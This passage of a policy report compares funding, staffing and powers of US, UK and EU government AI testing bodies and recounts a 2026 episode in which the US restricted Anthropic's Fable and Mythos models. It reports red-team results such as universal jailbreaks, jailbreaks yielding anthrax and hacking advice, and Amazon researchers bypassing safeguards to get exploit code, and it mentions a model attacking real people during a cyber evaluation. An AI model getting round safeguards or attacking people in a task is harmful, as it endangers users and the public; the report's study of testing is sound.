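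UK AISI can choose from more people than the US centre, which employs only US citizens. Xander Davies, an American who leads a red team at UK AISI, took the job instead of one at a technology company in San Francisco. In May 2024 UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, where it competes with the US centre for engineers.

Britain has been more relaxed about hiring from AI companies. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer, and its chief scientist and research director had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, at considerable cost, since Anthropic's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to perhaps $900 billion. By one account, the White House forced out Collin Burns because he had worked at Anthropic.

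UK AISI has priority access to national research computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Its £66 million budget is too small to cover them, so the gap in resources is wider than the gap in budgets. IFP's estimate for the US centre assumes that it pays for its own computing.

The institute also has close ties to the intelligence agencies. Beaumont had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some of the staff came from the intelligence services. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. Transformer adds that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which does roughly what CISA does in the United States. The US centre has similar contacts through its national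 security task force. But in June 2026 the president handed the lead on cyber testing to other agencies, while Britain has left that lead with a civilian team that publishes its work.

UK AISI also pays outside researchers. It has offered bounties for new evaluations and grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI safety. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, has over £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money goes to research projects, not to the testers, but UK AISI still runs a programme partly funded by a company whose models it tests.

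Britain's advantages did not include stable leadership. UK AISI had an interim director for much of the year to September 2026. At the end of that month Leung stepped down for personal reasons from her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI continued to publish throughout.

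### What the larger team delivers

UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*. The testers measured how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though they could still bypass every system they tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. To find a trend like this, a team has to attack successive models in much the same way, and a team that can barely keep up with new releases will struggle to do that.

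The AI Security Institute has also tracked how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On cyber tasks, it measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, which then narrowed to four to seven months. Governments can use such figures to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with abilities that only a few companies control today.

UK AISI's best-known result concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos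 5.1, the FT reports*. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably the model can complete the attack. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The findings quickly reached people outside the AI companies. By 16 April, while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public, the government had written to business leaders about the threat, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

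In May 2026 the New York Times watched testers send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In March the AI minister told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He didn't say how many or how serious they were.

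UK AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which it released in April 2024. Inspect handles much of the engineering around an evaluation. It sends prompts, lets the model use tools, manages long conversations and can have another model grade the answers. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests. A small team elsewhere can start from these and spend less time building and running its own tests.

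The institute also publishes awkward results about itself. In July 2026, a model attacked real people during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how researchers recreated the test to find out why.

UK AISI keeps a lot of its other work private, however, and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It is also unclear how much the companies tell UK AISI. It says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models.

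### Credit in developers' system cards

Developers publish a system card, or model card, with each major model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre.

This is evidence that the British team was finding flaws the companies thought worth reporting. But the comparison rests on Transformer's reading of two documents, and the pattern was different a year earlier. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 both companies described work on their safeguards with UK AISI and with CAISI. CAISI's takeover of other users' agents in ChatGPT Agent was a serious finding.

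The companies also write the cards and decide which findings to include. A flaw that the US centre reported in confidence, or passed to another agency in a classified assessment, might never appear. By Transformer's account, the US centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the June export controls took it offline, perhaps too late for a card written at the model's launch. A count of flaws also doesn't show which were dangerous. The cards are evidence of visible British success in mid-2026, but only weak evidence that the US centre found nothing.

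### How much of the difference money explains

Money explains the size of the British team but may not explain how many models it tests. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with about a sixth of the money and less than a third of the staff. That count is not equivalent to the 30 or so models behind the Trends Report, but neither figure suggests that the British test six times as many models. The extra money is easier to see in long-running research, grants, free software and public reports.

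Funding also does not explain why one team publishes and the other stopped for a time. CAISI paused in mid-2026 after officials told it to, and a better-funded centre would have received the same instruction.

In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter to him from its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He then read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute. The US centre has not had this continuity between parties.

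British politicians don't always get quick answers from the institute, though. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had been waiting almost two months for the institute to confirm a requested meeting.

Funding also did not guarantee access to models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did receive it. Anthropic gave no reason. Around the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

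Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report.

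It isn't known whether similar pressure lay behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". One withheld model and a request that lasted a few weeks are too little evidence for that judgment. But no British budget could have prevented either, because the companies and the government that can restrict them are American.

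Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and wants testing to be compulsory. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in Parliament that UK AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. The example is slightly unfair to UK AISI, which concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it is a reasonable objection to relying on voluntary tests alone.

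### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024. Legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for companies releasing general-purpose models from that date, but the office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By then those models will be at least two years old, so the delay matters little for testing the most advanced models.

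The Commission's main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it. Under Article 93 it can require the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose the fines described earlier. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

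The office can use these powers to check whether a company obeys the law. They do not amount to routine pre-deployment testing, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the office's approval.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a 2026 parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit therefore has between about 20 and 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI, and they have to support legal cases as well as understand models.

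There have been calls for more staff at the EU AI Office. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That article's title suggests that permission to hire would not have been enough.

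| | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan in fiscal 2026 | £66 million (about $89 million), before the extra £120 million | No clear public figure |
| Staff | No official count; $15 million pays for about 33 people at IFP's rates | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and support teams | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit |
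| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access to models, restrict models and impose fines |
| Published output | Reports on two American and several Chinese models, and guidance on testing | Trends Report, evaluations, research papers and free testing software | Code of practice and legal guidance; no known reports on individual models |

The office can make up for some of its shortage with outsiders. It has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, who will help with testing. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives technical support to the Commission department that includes the office. It is unclear how much testing the Commission will give to contractors.

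The office appears to have started by requesting information. On 29 August it sent formal requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Forkast (2026), and it had issued no fines by early September. If that is right, the safety unit had little more than one person for each company that received a request.

Europe's experience with Mythos is a reason not to expect too much from legal powers at first. Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model, but the agency began testing only in September 2026, after months of talks. It received Mythos 5, not the newer 5.1. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had published its results on Mythos Preview five months earlier. The comparison is not quite fair, because the European enforcement powers were only a few weeks old in September and belong to the Commission, not to ENISA. Those powers will not be properly tested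 until the Commission demands a model that its developer does not want to hand over.

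## Whether more capacity produces better oversight

The argument for giving a government testing team more people and money has three premises:

1. A team with more capacity finds more dangerous abilities and flaws, or finds them sooner.
2. Its findings reach the people who can do something about them.
3. Those people act on what they learn.

Extra capacity improves oversight much less when companies and officials rarely act on a team's findings. In a hypothetical case, a team finds half of the serious flaws in new models, 60 per cent of its findings reach someone in time, and half of those lead to action, so someone acts on 15 per cent of the flaws. If a bigger budget raises the share found to three-quarters, the share acted on rises to 22.5 per cent. But if companies and officials act on only a tenth of the findings that reach them in time, the same budget increase raises the share acted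 on from 3 to 4.5 per cent.

### What staffing changed at the Food and Drug Administration

Nobody has measured what an additional tester adds to an AI evaluation. Better evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers fees and use the money to hire reviewers. GAO reported in 2002 that the number of staff reviewing new drugs grew by 77 per cent in the first eight years. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

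The same law brought in review deadlines, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the extra staff. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when it had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. The study was not an experiment, so other changes at the agency may account for part of the effect.

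Speeding up reviews may not improve them. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. If they are right, reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline miss problems. AI testers with 30 days of early access are under similar pressure.

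In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 employees, but said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. In June the drug company KalVista said the FDA would miss the deadline for deciding on one of the company's drugs because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug a few weeks later. It still approved more than 40 new drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024. One year is too short to judge the effect of the cuts, because reviewers had done much of the work on those drugs before the staff left.

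The comparison between FDA drug review and AI testing is limited. When the FDA is short of reviewers, a product is late and its manufacturer complains. When the US centre is short of testers, the developer can release its model anyway, so the model is tested less thoroughly, and outsiders may never notice. Drug reviewers also receive clinical trial results that companies are legally required to submit, while AI testers have to negotiate access and run many of the tests themselves. A developer can also change a model's safeguards a week after the test, whereas an approved drug stays the same.

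The FDA evidence makes it likely that a larger centre could test more models in the time available, but it is much weaker evidence that the centre would find more flaws in each one.

### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

Events in June 2026 severely tested the other two premises. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

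The department used export controls, the rules that normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

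The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. CyberScoop found other security experts who disagreed with the government.

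On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

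### What rests on anonymous sources

Most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) relied on them for its account of the 24 hours before the order. It reports that Amazon called administration officials on the Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then reportedly spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release, and that nobody had objected.

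The administration's supporters blame Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken the government's request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

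Two other claims would change how the episode looks, but the evidence for them is thin. One unnamed White House official said that the NSA had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to a summary of press reports in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. If so, an agency with real expertise had at least looked at the evidence. The other claim, from a Washington Post report relayed in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, is that the order may have been ready before Fable came out. If so, the Amazon report may have been more the occasion for the order than its cause.

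### What the US centre contributed

Transformer wrote that the centre "seems" to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the centre's head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

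Transformer concluded that this work had little influence. It described the order as the outcome of a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. It also thought the centre played only a small part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This is the publication's own judgement, based partly on Politico's reporting. Its two unnamed sources on the centre's role said only that testing was continuing.

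Because the centre has not published its results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials overruled its testers, misunderstood them or never consulted them. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the testers already thought so on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted a product that its own experts considered well protected. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favourable verdict, and the testers may have reached that view only during the two weeks of repairs.

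A larger budget would probably have made little difference that Friday. The dispute was about whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. Testing that meant running a few prompts on those models, a small job compared with a full evaluation of 40 person-weeks. The centre could have done it quickly if officials had asked and waited for the answer.

The centre seems to have had more influence over how the restriction ended. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and his staff tested the new safeguards. Transformer gives much of the credit to the Treasury Secretary and the chief of staff, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. The tests may have helped them, since lifting a restriction is easier to argue for when government testers have checked the new safeguards.

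### How far the June case can be generalised

The executive order of 2 June called for a classified testing process, but the agencies had until August to build it. The June restriction therefore came before there was a normal procedure to follow, as the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a repair, neither of which the order settles.

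By July, companies and policy groups worried that the government was not open enough about how it influenced the release of new models. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, expected those worries to persist because civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating. In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models under the NSA's review. If he is right, officials act on test results when they come from an agency they trust.

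A company that hears about a flaw in confidence can fix it without a public argument, and developers have fixed many of the flaws that British testers found. Test results are less likely to change anything when the remedy is a delay or a recall, because somebody then has to overrule a company that wants to sell its product.

Other people who could use the findings may never see them. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework for reviewing models. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why the centre could not publish its assessments, and complained that it was withholding findings about manipulated content in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). However, NIST lists an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out the day after Khanna's letter.

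### Putting the centre into law

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the most modest remedy. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It would give the centre a legal basis for five years and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Testing would stay voluntary, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) denies the centre any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power.

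The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027, and appropriators would still have to provide the money. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which is more than IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped centre. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call. Transformer gives a different but compatible explanation, that House rules keep such bills below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. The House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said at the committee's June session that she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported.

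One of the bill's less noticed clauses may do more than the money to address the problem that June exposed. Under the clause, the White House could no longer leave the centre's director out of any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the assessments.

Another clause could instead weaken oversight. It would bar any government body from using information that a developer had shared with the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. This encourages companies to cooperate. But if the centre discovered a serious danger from shared information, the Commerce Department might not be able to base a restriction on it, though it could still act on a tip from a rival company. Courts would have to decide how far the ban extended.

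The bill does less about secrecy and the centre's place in government. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, so a halt like the one in June would remain possible. The study of moving the centre out of NIST is also optional.

### Licensed auditors and power over releases

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, went further by having the centre license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations". A frontier developer would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would authorise $300 million for the centre over three years and let it pay some experts more than the usual federal limits.

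With private auditors, the centre would need fewer testers of its own, but it would need staff who could judge the quality of audits. The draft failed for other reasons. Most Democrats opposed its overriding of many state AI laws, and some Republicans said that regulation could harm innovation. By July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

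*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over releases | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
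| H.R. 9363 | The centre, by voluntary agreement | None | Through committee, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors | None; the audit is compulsory, the advice is not | Draft, stalled |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan, without Obernolte's formal support |
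| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

The SAFE AI Act would connect testing with decisions most closely, because government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. It would also need by far the most government testers. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time when a single company can release four models in seven weeks.

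### Would a legal duty to test slow innovation?

AI companies argued against an earlier draft of the June order, saying that mandatory testing before release would slow American innovation and put them at a competitive disadvantage, according to The Next Web. The president agreed at least in part, since he postponed the signing over concerns that the policy could weaken the country's technological edge (Newsday).

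The objection is strong if Congress makes testing compulsory without paying for enough testers. At IFP's rates, $20 million would pay for about 44 people. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, they could do about 24 thorough evaluations a year by hand. At the assumed autumn pace of 12 major releases every three months, developers would release 48 models a year, and half would still be untested at the end of it. A team of 100 could test them all, for about $46 million a year. The FDA's experience also suggests that adding staff can shorten a queue.

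The objection has little force against H.R. 9363, because a developer could decline to take part. Companies can also face delays without a testing law. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best model because of an order that no testing statute governed. A predictable 30-day wait may harm a company less than a phone call with a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic has since called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and for a legal process under which the government could block unsafe models.

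### An industry-run standards body

The White House may also leave more of the work to the companies, through the self-regulatory organisation that Daws describes. Jay Clayton, the official who may permit it, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar arrangement for American stockbrokers. They answer to FINRA, an industry-funded body that writes rules and can fine or expel its members, but the commission has to approve them.

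The case for such a body is mainly about expertise. Developers employ many of the best people in the field, can pay them far more than a government can, and own the computers. After the June restriction, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
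- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

If everyone had accepted such a scale in June, the argument about Amazon's report might have been much shorter. The companies probably know better than any official what the scale should include.

They are worse placed to apply it to one another. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops its own. A body run by such companies could treat its members leniently or obstruct a newcomer. It would also lack the classified knowledge of weapons and intrusion methods that is one of the main reasons for governments to test models.

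The White House accord with six developers is an early trial of self-regulation. When the president previewed it in September, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that it raised questions about enforcement. The White House published deadlines in early December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. An industry body could usefully write technical standards, but a government team would still have to check whether companies met them.

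### Money without legal powers

Transformer argues that even a budget as large as Britain's might not give the centre the authority it needs for its job, because nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. The June case supports this. The government already had the power to take a product away from every customer, and it used that power with little apparent help from the people who had tested it.

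More money can help even without new powers. With more staff, the centre could test more models and report more flaws for developers to repair, an approach that works reasonably well without compulsion. Powers without staff achieve little, as the EU AI Office may find with a safety unit of just over 40 people. If Congress mainly wants companies to repair flaws, it can start with money. If it wants test results to decide whether a dangerous model is released, it has to first give the testers a formal part in that decision, and then enough staff to avoid delaying releases.

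### Prospects in the new Congress

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

AI safety has some support in both parties. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). One of its Democratic leaders, Don Beyer, helped write the SAFE AI Act. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a joint safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems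 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

A new version of H.R. 9363 seems most likely to become law. Nobody on the committee voted against it, its Republican chairman wants to spend more, and the president's science adviser agrees that the centre needs more resources. It would be much harder to get the president to accept a licensing law, because in June he preferred voluntary testing. But his administration has blocked one company's models and reportedly held back others, so the MONITOR Act would partly write into law what officials already do.
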